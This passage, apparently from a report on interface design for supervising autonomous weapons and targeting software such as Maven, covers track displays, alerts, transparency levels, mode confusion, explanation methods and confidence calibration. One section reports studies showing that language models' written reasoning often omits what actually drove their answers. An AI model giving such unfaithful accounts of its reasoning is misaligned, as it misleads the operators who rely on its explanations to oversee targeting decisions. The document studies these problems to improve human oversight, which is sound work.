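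The track history plotted altitude against distance from the ship and showed both sides' weapon ranges on the same plot. An officer could see whether an aircraft was climbing and whether it was close enough to hit the ship, without remembering or comparing any numbers. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed a general approach of this kind, called ecological interface design, in which displays show physical limits and relations directly. This keeps limits such as maximum range visible even in situations the designers did not foresee. However, the range shown depends on which weapon the aircraft carries, so if the software misidentifies an airliner as a fighter, the display draws a fighter's missile range around it and makes the mistake more convincing.

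Hutchins and colleagues distinguish "status" displays, which show the user the situation, from "command" displays, which show only what to do. They chose status displays because an officer who sees only "engage" has to work backwards from the order to its reasons. The response manager combined the two by listing each action beside a pointer that showed how close the track had come. In a refined version, the designers added an arrow to each track's readout to show whether its altitude was rising, steady or falling, which was close to what Admiral Crowe had asked for in 1988.

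Morrison and colleagues tested the earlier version with eight expert teams. Each team ran four simulated peacekeeping missions near a coast, two with the prototype and two with the existing displays alone, for 32 runs in total. In the missions, many aircraft and ships appeared in a short time, and many were hard to identify. The researchers varied the order of the missions and gave every team training and two practice runs.

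At set moments, the researchers asked each team which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. With the prototype, teams named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through the missions. There was no clear difference late in the missions, perhaps because the threats were obvious by then. Teams using the prototype were also significantly more likely to defend against imminent threats in time, but they issued about as many warnings as without it.

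The officers talked less about basic sensor data when they had the prototype, and the drop was statistically significant (t(15) = 2.16, p < .05). They made fewer requests to clarify speed, altitude and electronic signals, all of which the prototype showed. Requests about where a track was on the map did not become less common, because the prototype was not linked to the map. This suggests that the officers were using the information on the screen, and that the benefit didn't come just from having something new to look at.

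Observers checked once a minute, and the officers were looking at the prototype in 66% of those checks. They rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7. But they disliked the comparison to normal values, and the Navy's designers dropped it, even though it was the part that most directly supported feature matching, the officers' most common way of thinking. This suggests that a sound task analysis does not guarantee a display that people want to use. The officers also asked for a longer priority list and the ability to override its order and the software's threat assessments.

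Eight teams are a small sample, and Morrison and colleagues could not separate the effects of the prototype's individual parts. They infer from their other results that the prototype reduced workload, but report no direct measurement of it. The officers themselves also decided whether to fire. The experiment therefore supports showing trends and priorities to the operator of an autonomous weapon, but it provides no evidence that she would stop a wrong attack in time.

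### Alerts and the cost of interrupting

An alert has to reach an operator who isn't looking at the ranked list. Suppose each of the 40 tracks at the hypothetical post triggers an alert every five minutes, for example for a change of course or a lost radio reply. The supervisor then gets eight alerts a minute, but if each takes her ten seconds, she can handle only six. After ten minutes, 20 alerts are waiting and she has done nothing else.

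Designers can reduce the number of alerts by grouping them by cause. A failed radar may produce 40 separate "track lost" alerts when the operator needs only one, about the radar. Designers can then prioritize the remaining alerts by what the operator has to do and how soon. A track that the system will fire at within 30 seconds should trigger a sound, while a routine change of course should get at most a mark beside the track's symbol.

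Designers can also cap interruptions, for example at two sounds a minute, with the other alerts waiting silently in order of priority. But three aircraft may attack in the same minute, and the third warning would have to wait. If designers exempt the most urgent alerts, the cap will work only if few alerts qualify, and each engineering team will have reasons to exempt alerts about its own part of the system. One possible rule is to exempt an alert only if the operator can act on it and will lose the chance by waiting.

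The TADMUS designers tried gentler signals. Officers had rated the prototype's text list of alerts as harder to use than its quick-look displays. The refined version instead had a row of small buttons for the most urgent tracks, with a coloured mark to show that a track had a new alert since the officer last opened it. The buttons changed places when priorities changed, so that the movement would alert an officer focused on a single track. Each alert also showed its age, because officers cared more about that than the time it had occurred. Morrison and colleagues describe these changes but had not finished testing them.

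### Does a simpler display only hide the complexity?

Researchers in cognitive systems engineering, who study people and machines as one working system, object that merging, grouping and ranking data simplify the screen but not the weapon or the battlefield. On a normal day, the operator doesn't notice the remaining complexity, and the simpler screen saves her effort when she already has time to spare. When something unusual happens, she has no spare time, but she must search through several menus for the relevant data and then deal with the full complexity, which she has had little practice doing.

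The usual reply is that operators can still reach the detail if the main screen shows a summary and lets them open the evidence beneath it. Hutchins and colleagues report that people who tried early versions of the Navy's prototype asked for the raw data when deciding whether to engage, so the designers made it available on request for any track. In the comparison to normal values, an officer who moved the cursor over a coloured square could read which radar the ship had detected, which aircraft carried that radar, and which missile to expect, information he would previously have had to ask a colleague for.

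This answers only part of the objection, because operators can check a label quickly but won't look if they have no doubt about it, like the air-defence adviser aboard the Vincennes. In the Navy's experiment, the officers mostly used the upper half of the prototype, which held the quick summaries. But they found the basis for assessment a substantial help when the data conflicted and they had time to read it.

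Layered detail is therefore likely to work only if the summary shows when the details are worth opening. A label based on one brief radio reply should look different from one supported by five sensors, and the symbol for a group of airliners should change when the evidence about one of them conflicts. These marks take up some of the space that the summary saved, and designers have to keep them rare, or the operator will learn to ignore them as she would a constant alarm.

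### Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System, the US military's flagship software for finding and managing targets, applies many of these methods on a large scale. It is not an autonomous weapon, because people decide whether to follow its recommendations. The fullest public description of its display is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank that relied partly on unpublished documents by Palantir, the company that integrates the software.

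In 2024 the American command for the Middle East fed the system data from 179 sources. The user sees one map. Software searches drone and satellite video for possible targets and puts a yellow box around each. When the user selects one, the system ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could attack it, and the user can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike. The interface also changes with the user's role and security clearance (Probasco, 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*).

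This removes much clerical work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) gives the official figure as "six, eight, ten". Drew Cukor, who founded the project, recalls that analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. He has a stake in the comparison, and the figures sound like an estimate, but it is believable that analysts spent much more time gathering data than analysing it.

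The yellow boxes draw attention to what the software has found. As with any filter, users can overlook what it leaves out, in this case a vehicle or person that has no box because the software missed it. Probasco reports that soldiers noticed the detection software getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. They knew the system well enough to notice this, but a newer user might have assumed that an area with few boxes was empty.

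It is also unclear how much of the saved time goes into checking. In exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people, according to Probasco. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people split these equally and each decided alone, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

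GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. In it, Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book on the project, describes an artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" without seeing much of why the software had flagged each target. If her account is right, Maven's display gave him a manageable list but didn't give him the means to judge it, or at least didn't get him to use them.

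One man's experience cannot show how common this is. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) asserts that AI targeting systems overload their users, but she offers no measurements. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgment, but it offers no measurements either. The published figures count targets, users and staff. To settle the question, someone would have to record how often users open the evidence behind a yellow box and how often they reject a wrong one.

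The number of Maven users is growing. NATO's version became fully operational on 22 June 2026 (Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). In October the US Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan at the US Army's centre for command methods, said that units were getting Maven "so fast" that instructors had to deliver training as quickly as possible. Layered detail depends on that training, because new users have to learn which evidence they can open and when to re-examine a detection.

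## Showing what the system is doing and what it will do next

A good list of tracks may show the supervisor at the invented post at once which of her 40 tracks matters most, but not that a launcher is preparing to fire at it. Transparency means showing, while the system runs, what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. The word can also mean nearly the opposite. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) notes that an interface for a remote-controlled robot can count as transparent when the operator no longer notices the machinery in between. This section uses the first meaning because the supervisor of a weapon needs to see what the machinery is doing.

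### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out the model that experimenters use most often. The model has three levels of information that an "agent", meaning software or a robot that pursues goals with some independence, should show the person supervising it. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals, and the actions it intends or proposes. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints it takes into account. Level 3 covers the predicted outcome, the chance of success, and how uncertain the prediction is.

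At the invented post, track 27 is an aircraft 30 kilometres away, approaching at 250 metres per second. The post is under veto control, and the system plans to launch an interceptor in 40 seconds, when the aircraft will be 20 kilometres out. The interceptor flies at 750 metres per second, so the two close at a kilometre per second and meet 20 seconds after launch, 15 kilometres from the post.

| Level | What the screen shows for track 27 | What the supervisor can do with it |
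|---|---|---|
| 1: goal, status and action | "Defending airfield. Launcher 2 fires in 40 seconds unless you hold." | Stop the launch |
| 2: reasoning | "Hostile: no radio reply, left air route 2 minutes ago. Launcher 1 out of order." | Notice a fact the system lacks, such as a pilot's report of a failed radio |
| 3: outcome and uncertainty | "Impact in 60 seconds, 15 km out. Chance of a hit 70–90%. Wreckage falls inside this circle. Last useful launch in 93 seconds." | See that wreckage may fall on a ferry, or that there is time to check |

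The last item assumes that the interceptor must hit the aircraft at least five kilometres out. The aircraft reaches that distance in 100 seconds and the interceptor needs about seven seconds to fly that far, so the supervisor has about 93 seconds to decide whether to fire. With level 1 alone, she would think she had only 40. If she used all of the extra 53 seconds, however, she would have no time for a second shot.

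The levels follow the order of Endsley's perception, understanding and projection, but a screen can show level 3 without level 2, whereas a person has to perceive what is there before projecting what will happen. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. That would suit air defence, but researchers have hardly tested it. All 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed compared less information with more, increasing the amount in steps.

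Leaving out the reasons can also keep the operator from correcting the system's plan. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical agent that plans around three constraints, one of which the operator knows from intelligence reports to be irrelevant. She can tell the agent to ignore it only if she can see that the plan depends on it. Similarly, the system at the post might avoid launcher 3 because of a friendly helicopter that landed ten minutes ago.

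Chen and colleagues say the model's purpose is calibrated trust, so a transparent display should make people trust a bad system less. They also expect the extra information to add to the operator's workload, and hope that good graphics and ready-made calculations will offset some of this.

### Drawing intentions and forecasts

The display can show much of this information graphically instead of in text. In FLEX-IT, a prototype for controlling uncrewed vehicles, a proposed route appears on the map as a dashed line and becomes solid when the operator confirms the plan. A design by Kilgore and Voshell makes an icon larger the sooner the vehicle can reach the target, and fainter the less suitable the vehicle is for the job. If the software passes over the nearest vehicle, the operator can see why from its large but faint icon. The display could use the same scheme for the launchers at the post.

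One symbol can show only a limited amount of information clearly. Chen and colleagues describe an icon that combined five kinds of evidence about risk and trustworthiness. They object that users would have to memorise too many combinations and that two different states could look almost the same.

For uncertain forecasts, they recommend ranges and graphics over single probabilities, which people tend to misread. They cite an air-traffic experiment by Bass and colleagues in which limits drawn around an aircraft's speed and heading helped more than a single probability did. Adding the projected path did not significantly improve accuracy further.

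Their advice to present military outcomes as chances of success, and not of failure, is harder to accept for a weapon. It rests on research showing that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. But "90% chance of a hit" counts as success even if the target is an airliner. A display that follows the advice should at least show beside it what the attack would do if the classification were wrong. (How to explain a classification, and how to show confidence in it, is a separate problem.)

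### Who acts next

The message "fires in 40 seconds unless you hold" is true only under veto control, so the supervisor needs to know the control mode to interpret the rest of the screen.

A single label such as "AUTO" is a poor way to show what a system will do, because the system can treat different types of target differently. The Patriot batteries that shot down an F/A-18 in 2003 were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. A better panel would have one line for each type of target and show who acts, for example: "Missiles: system fires unless you hold. Aircraft: system waits for your yes. Helicopters: system never fires."

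*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes a broader version of this, which the researcher Joseph Lyons proposed in 2013. In Lyons's account, the person and the robot should share an understanding of who is responsible for each task and how much autonomy the robot currently has. If the robot can override a human order, the operator should know when and why it might do so.

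The panel must also show what would make the system change modes. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe agents that take over part of a task in preset circumstances, for example when the person is overloaded or reacts too slowly, and hand control back afterwards. Lyons proposes that the robot monitor the operator for distress or fatigue and, if her limitations become a safety concern, recommend more autonomy or take control. This may be sensible in a robot that carries supplies, but in a weapon it changes what the operator's silence means when she is least likely to notice the change.

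Suppose the post normally runs under approval control but switches to veto control when more than five hostile tracks are present. The supervisor is examining one of five hostile tracks and has not answered the requests to fire at the other four. Under approval control, the system cannot attack those four until she approves. When a sixth hostile track appears, the post switches to veto control, and the system can now attack all four unless she vetoes the requests.

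Human-factors researchers call this kind of mistake "mode confusion". The operator believes the system is in one mode when it is in another, or knows the mode but misunderstands what that mode does. The five-track rule is especially dangerous because she can make this mistake without touching anything.

A display can warn her before the switch: "One more hostile track and the system will fire without your approval." A distinct sound can mark the change itself, and each track's symbol can show which rule applies to it, since she will be looking at the tracks and not at a panel in the corner. Designers could also keep the four unanswered tracks under approval control until she deals with them. Or they could require her to accept any change of mode, but then a real missile attack might get through while she was too busy to accept. The commander and the designers have to choose between these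 options before anyone activates the weapon, and the supervisor has to know what they chose.

When operators are confused about which mode a system is in, a familiar command can have an effect they don't expect, as happened with the Patriot order "Bring your launchers to ready." The interface should show the effect of a command before the operator gives it. In the Patriot case, the screen could have displayed "Launcher 1 will fire immediately at one track" beside the "ready" control.

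### Limits, and proof that a command has worked

The screen should also show the limits on an autonomous weapon's target types, area and running time. A map boundary and a clock showing when permission to fire expires are easy to draw, but they can mislead operators if the display compares them only with the current situation.

Suppose the post may shoot aircraft down only over the sea, and the coast is 14 kilometres away. The planned impact on track 27, at 15 kilometres, is within the limit. If the supervisor delays the launch by ten seconds to check something, the impact moves to about 13 kilometres, over land. The system has to launch within 45 seconds to keep the impact over the sea, so the "last useful launch in 93 seconds" in the earlier table is 48 seconds too late. The display therefore has to check the predicted impact against each limit and recalculate the remaining time.

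Limits are also only as reliable as the measurements behind them. If the radar can be wrong by a kilometre, an aircraft that appears half a kilometre inside the permitted area may be outside it, so the display should show the boundary as a band rather than a thin line. A limit on target types depends on the system's own classification. "Military aircraft only" does not protect an airliner that the software has labelled a fighter, and a supervisor who sees a green tick beside that limit may think the target type has been independently confirmed.

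After the operator presses "hold fire", the countdown should keep running until the screen shows "Launcher 2 stopped". It should not stop at "Hold sent" or "Hold received". If the launcher does not reply within two seconds, the screen might show "No reply. Launch still due in 11 seconds", which gives the operator a chance to telephone the launcher's crew.

The interface should also show when a data link is broken. A display that has stopped updating looks the same as one with nothing new to report, so each launcher's status should show how old it is, such as "last report 14 seconds ago". The supervisor should be able to see whether the launcher will hold fire or continue its attack while the link is down.

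### Testing the three levels

In one common test of the levels, software recommends a plan and a person accepts or rejects it, which is close to approval control. The test measures how often people accept right advice, which for a weapon means intercepting a real missile, and how often they reject wrong advice, which means sparing an airliner. The two rates matter separately because an overall score can rise when only the first improves.

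In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), college students defended a base with several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a main plan and an alternative. Every student completed eight missions with level 1, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels. The main recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence.

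Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) used the base-defence task again in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, the study started with levels 1 and 2, then added projections, and then added uncertainty separately.

In Australia, Bhaskara, Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and others have used a simpler task for several years. The most recent version appears in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025). Students chose one of two uncrewed vehicles for each mission by comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. A decision aid called the Recommender advised them which to choose, but its advice was wrong in 20% of missions because it had missed a factor such as rain or miscalculated that factor's effect.

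The low-transparency display showed how the Recommender weighted the three criteria, which roughly corresponds to level 1. The high-transparency display, which corresponded to all three levels, also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each criterion, with bar graphs of the scores and the factors behind them. In the first experiment, 73 students previewed each mission for six seconds and then had up to 24 seconds to decide. In the second, 88 students had up to 30 seconds to decide, with no preview. The researchers then pooled these two experiments with four earlier ones.

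| Experiment | Change in display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Response time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Level 1 to all three | More often | More often | No longer | No higher |
| Stowers and colleagues | Levels 1 and 2 to all three with uncertainty | More correct decisions overall | Part of the overall result | Longer | No higher |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 73 students | Low to high | 92%, up from 88% | No significant change | No significant change | Not compared |
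| Tatasciore and colleagues, 88 students | Low to high | More often | No significant change | Shorter | No significant change |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, pooled | Low to high | More often | No significant change | Shorter | Lower |

The results in the fourth column are worrying. In 2022, van de Merwe and colleagues reported that three experiments had found improvements in both accepting right proposals and rejecting wrong ones. The pooled Australian results of 2025 show only the first improvement. People became better overall at telling right advice from wrong, but this was because they accepted more of the right advice. They also became more inclined to agree with the Recommender whatever it advised.

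The gain was modest. In the first 2025 experiment, the Recommender was right in 40 of every 50 missions, so an increase from 88% to 92% means that a student accepted between one and two more of those 40 recommendations. Students did not become reliably better at catching the ten wrong ones.

### Why the results conflict

The difference may come partly from the kind of mistake the software made. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the student could have information that the agent lacked, and a list of the agent's reasons would reveal the omission. When the Recommender miscalculated, the high-transparency display showed the wrong score as a bar, sometimes with a green border around the wrong vehicle. The student could catch the error only by comparing the graph with the map. If this explanation is right, showing reasons would help an operator who has heard about a ceasefire more than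 it would have helped the Patriot crew whose software had misclassified a Tornado.

An aid's reliability also affects how carefully people check it. Students whose agent is wrong in three missions out of eight soon learn to check it, and the Recommender was wrong one time in five. A fielded weapon would presumably be wrong much less often than either aid. Its operator would have less practice at finding errors and more reason to agree, so the laboratory results may well underestimate how often operators would approve wrong attacks. Transparency can also help with the opposite problem, where people reject good advice from an unreliable aid, which is the subject of *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024).

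Another limit is that transparency did not remove the harm done by high time pressure or competing tasks in earlier experiments reported by Tatasciore and colleagues. A supervisor with 40 seconds and 39 other tracks has both problems.

Layout may explain the conflicting results on response time. Mercado and colleagues presented information through text, a pie chart and the appearance of vehicles on the map. In their follow-up, Stowers and colleagues moved much of the information to a separate area below the map, as text and sliding scales. Students in that study took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read and had to look away from the map to read it.

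Adding more detail does not always help. In an experiment that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe, participants guided a convoy while an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. Some saw only the recommendation, some also saw a reason ("Dense fog ahead"), and some saw both the reason and the age of the information ("1 hour"). Participants who saw the recommendation and the reason accepted recommendations uncritically less often and chose better routes. Those who also saw the age of the information performed only about as well as those who saw no reason.

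The Navy officers in the previous section did want to know the age of every alert, but an alert's age told them how long they had neglected it. A driver who sees an hour-old report of fog has to guess whether the fog has lifted. In a second experiment, where participants knew more about both routes, reasons seemed to harm mainly people who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

The results on uncertainty are also mixed. Stowers and colleagues found that performance was best when the display included it, but Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017) had warned in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* that it could lower trust and perceived usability. In a simulation with a robot that carried supplies for a squad, marking uncertain information did not improve participants' understanding of the robot. They were only monitoring it, so they may have had no use for the markings. In another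 experiment with uncrewed vehicles, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not*, showing participants how confident the automation was did not make their use of it more accurate.

Who took part also matters. Twelve of the 17 experiments in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues used people without expertise in the job, mostly students or local residents, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Students lack the knowledge that might help a soldier spot a bad plan, but they also haven't spent years using a system that was nearly always right, which might lead a soldier to trust it too much.

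Practice seems to matter at least as much. In the second 2025 experiment, high transparency improved students' ability to tell right advice from wrong when they had it in their last block of 50 missions, but made no difference when they had it in their first. People may need more than an hour or two in a laboratory to learn how to use a detailed display.

### When the system acts by itself

An autonomous weapon under veto control acts unless its operator intervenes. Of the 17 experiments in the review, six involved responding to proposals, five involved supervising automation and intervening when necessary, and six involved only watching. The results for supervision were moderately good, with some gains in situation awareness and performance. The results for watching were unclear, partly because participants who only watched did little that researchers could measure as performance.

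The closest comparison with an autonomous weapon comes from nuclear power plants. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed control-room operators. In the first two, displays showed what automatic controllers were doing to individual parts of the plant, and operators responded faster to faults and reported less workload. In the third, an automated agent carried out whole procedures and had its own displays. The benefits disappeared, and operators detected fewer deviations in the plant.

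Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators may not have had the capacity to monitor the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away. This is only one experiment, and it concerned a power station, not a weapon. But the supervisor at the post must also watch two things at once, the aircraft and the software that is about to fire at them. This is a reason to show the planned launch on the track's own symbol instead of on another screen, and to be cautious about applying results from recommendation software to veto control.

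### Letting the operator choose

If too little information hides mistakes and too much hinders operators, designers might let them choose how much to see. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this as a third condition in both 2025 experiments. They expected people to read the details more carefully if they had asked for them.

Students asked for high transparency in only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it caused no delay and added little clutter. Twelve of the 73 students and 21 of the 88 never used it. Their decisions were no more accurate when they could choose than with either fixed display.

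Participants in the first experiment did ask for more detail on missions they considered difficult. But they asked at similar rates when the stakes were high (40%) and low (37%), and the difference was not statistically significant. The stakes were only a larger or smaller deduction from a cash bonus, and an operator might behave differently with lives at risk. Even so, the finding raises a concern about layered displays, which depend on people opening the evidence when a mistake would be serious. At the post, it would be safer to show the most important reason for an attack automatically and require a button press only for the rest.

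The amount of detail could instead depend on the stage of the mission. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) recommends fuller information during planning and when uncertainty is high, and simpler cues for familiar tasks. For a weapon, this would mean showing the full reasoning and the effect of each limit before activation, when the operator and commander have time to debate them. During an attack, the screen would show the next action, its likely outcome and one main reason.

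The system could also show some of the detail after the mission. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), 66 people supervised simulated ground vehicles and then had a training review that could include a replay with the road, the obstacles and the vehicle's autonomy marked in colour. A similar replay could show the post's supervisor when the mode changed and what the system was about to do while she was watching another track.

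## Explaining a target classification and how sure the system is

The screen for track 27 showed two reasons for the label "hostile": the aircraft had not answered a radio query and had left its air route. Software that follows rules written by programmers can easily produce such an explanation by printing the rules that applied, but a machine-learned classifier has no such rules to print.

Engineers train a classifier on thousands of labelled examples, using an algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until its answers match the labels. A classifier for camera images may have millions of weights. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by some of them, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers to produce one score for each type of aircraft. Engineers can print every calculation to get a complete record of how the classifier reached "fighter", but the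 printout would be too long for anyone to read, and no line in it would correspond to a feature such as swept wings.

Puscas describes simpler "white box" models, whose results are easier to explain, as far less powerful than "black box" models. Cynthia Rudin disputes this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that when the data consist of a modest number of meaningful values, a white box model is often about as accurate. A track's speed, altitude and radio replies are such values, so designers should try a white box model for them first. For camera images, designers will probably need a black box model and have to explain its results afterwards.

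### Four kinds of explanation

A heat map highlights the parts of an image that most affected the classifier's score. The software may calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, or cover one patch at a time and record how far the score falls. Both methods use the real classifier, but the heat map can still mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo, Justin Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same heat maps, so those maps mostly traced the edges in the image. Even a sound heat map shows only where the evidence is. If it highlights something under a wing, the supervisor can't tell whether the score rose because the object resembled a missile or a fuel tank.

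A list of weighted features works better for data that aren't images. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). For one classification, it works as follows:

1. Describe the case in features a person can read, such as "no radio reply" and "off its air route".
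2. Make many altered copies of the case by switching some of these features off.
3. Run each copy, z, through the classifier and record its score, f(z).
4. Give each copy a weight, π(z), that is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a simple model, g, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the recorded scores.
6. Show the operator the number that g attaches to each feature.

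In the fifth step, the software looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g),

where Ω(g) is a penalty for using many features. The first term keeps g close to the classifier and the second keeps it short enough to read.

Suppose the classifier at the invented post gives track 27 a hostile score of 0.87. With two features, the case has only four versions. If all four count equally, the best fit gives each feature a weight of 0.40.

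| Radio reply | On its air route | Classifier's score | LIME's simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| No | Yes | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Yes | No | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.07 | −0.03 |

The supervisor sees "no radio reply: +0.40". She then hears from a neighbouring unit that the pilot's radio has failed, so she subtracts 0.40 and gets 0.47, which still looks fairly threatening. But the classifier would have given 0.27 if the pilot had replied. It responds mostly to the two features together, and a weighted sum cannot represent that. Counting the nearest copies more heavily would correct the answer when one feature changes but make it worse when two do. LIME samples the classifier's real behaviour but shows the operator a simpler model. Puscas notes that LIME has at times been unreliable. One cause is that it normally picks its altered copies at random, so two runs on the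 same track can give different lists.

Showing similar past examples suits experienced officers, because the Navy's studies found that they mostly compare events with ones they have met before. The screen might show the five stored tracks nearest to track 27, with what each turned out to be. The classifier itself uses these examples only if it works by comparing tracks with stored ones, as some simple methods do. Otherwise, a separate search finds them afterwards, and they show which cases the network represents similarly but not which properties raised the score. The designers should show the nearest examples of every type, because five fighters would look conclusive to a supervisor who didn't know that the sixth-nearest track was an airliner with a broken radio.

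The screen can also show a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed the answer, such as "With a radio reply, this track would score 27%." The software runs the real classifier on the altered case, so the explanation describes the classifier's behaviour accurately, though it leaves out the steps that led to the score. In the radio example, it would have given the supervisor the right figure where LIME did not. It also shows her which fact is worth checking. However, there are usually many possible changes, and the software has to choose which to show. "Would be an airliner if it flew 40 metres per second slower" may be true but useless to her. A counterfactual also describes only the classifier's output, which a fighter might change by answering radio queries with a civilian code.

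### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can turn a target classification into a readable paragraph. If it receives only the track's data and another program's label, it has no information about how that program reached the label. Its paragraph gives plausible reasons for calling the aircraft hostile, which may not be the reasons that produced the score.

Even when a language model makes the classification itself, its written reasons are unreliable evidence of how it did so. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Newer models may do better or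 worse, so a similar test is needed before assuming that they do better.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit. When the model was asked how it got the result, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

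The hints in the first experiment resemble a label left by an earlier operator. Suppose an operator typed "F-14" into a track's record on weak evidence, as happened aboard the Vincennes, and the label is still there. A language model might classify the aircraft because of that label, then write a convincing explanation based on the aircraft's speed and altitude. The supervisor would mistake the explanation for a second, independent judgement. Designers can test for this before the weapon enters service by removing the stated reason from the data and running the classification again. If the stated reason was that the aircraft was off its air route, and the classification stays the same after the data are changed to put it back on the route, the explanation was probably wrong about the cause.

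### What an operator can do with "87%"

Puscas considers a screen that shows an "87% probability that X is a legitimate target". She asks whether 87% is enough to attack, what the other 13% means, and whether the screen should show 87% certainty or 13% uncertainty. Matthew Johnson, a human-robot teamwork researcher, told her that a system giving such a figure is little more than an "AI that mimics a relationship with the human via numbers".

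The screen should show what the software has estimated, such as "fighter, 87%", and should not call the target "legitimate". A classifier can estimate whether an object is a fighter, but whether anyone may attack it also depends on orders, the law and who is nearby, and training images contain none of this.

When the system is 87% sure that a track is a fighter, the remaining 13% is more useful if the screen shows what else the track could be. A supervisor who sees "Fighter 87%, airliner 11%, drone 2%" knows to check for an airliner, but she has much less to worry about if the screen shows "Fighter 87%, enemy drone 13%." Whether the screen shows certainty or uncertainty matters less if it gives both as counts, such as "Of 100 tracks like this, 87 were fighters and 13 were not."

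The screen can make that claim only if the designers have checked it. Calibrated confidence means that the figure matches how often the system is right, so that about 80% of the cases marked 80% are correct. In symbols,

P(hostile | figure shown = p) = p

for every p the screen can show. To check it, testers collect many tracks with the same figure and count the hostile ones. If 150 of 200 tracks marked 87% turn out to be hostile, the screen should have shown 75%.

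Such overconfidence is common. Chuan Guo, Geoff Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the networks of that time were more accurate than older ones but less well calibrated. They also found a simple repair, which is to divide the classifier's internal score, s, by a number T before a formula such as 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns it into a probability. At the post, a score of 1.9 gives 87% without the repair and 75% with T = 1.73. The repair keeps the tracks in the same order of suspicion and makes the probabilities match the actual frequencies, provided new tracks resemble those that engineers used to choose T.

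Even a calibrated 87% isn't enough to decide whether to fire. If the system attacked 100 such tracks, about 13 of the attacks would hit something it had misclassified. Whether that is tolerable depends on what those 13 are and what the other 87 would do if nobody stopped them. The commander has to decide this before the shift starts, because a supervisor with 40 seconds doesn't have time to. The supervisor can use the figure to decide which track to check first and what to check it for. But a calibrated figure can also be useless. If 20 of every 1,000 tracks are hostile, a screen that marks every track "2% hostile" is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help her tell which ones are hostile.

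### When attackers are rare

Suppose the classifier at the post correctly flags 95% of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On a quiet day, 20 of 1,000 tracked aircraft are hostile.

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 931 | 932 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The classifier is right about 950 of the 1,000 tracks, so its maker can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. But only 19 of the 68 flagged tracks are hostile, or about 28%. There are so many harmless aircraft that 5% of them outnumber nearly all of the attackers. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

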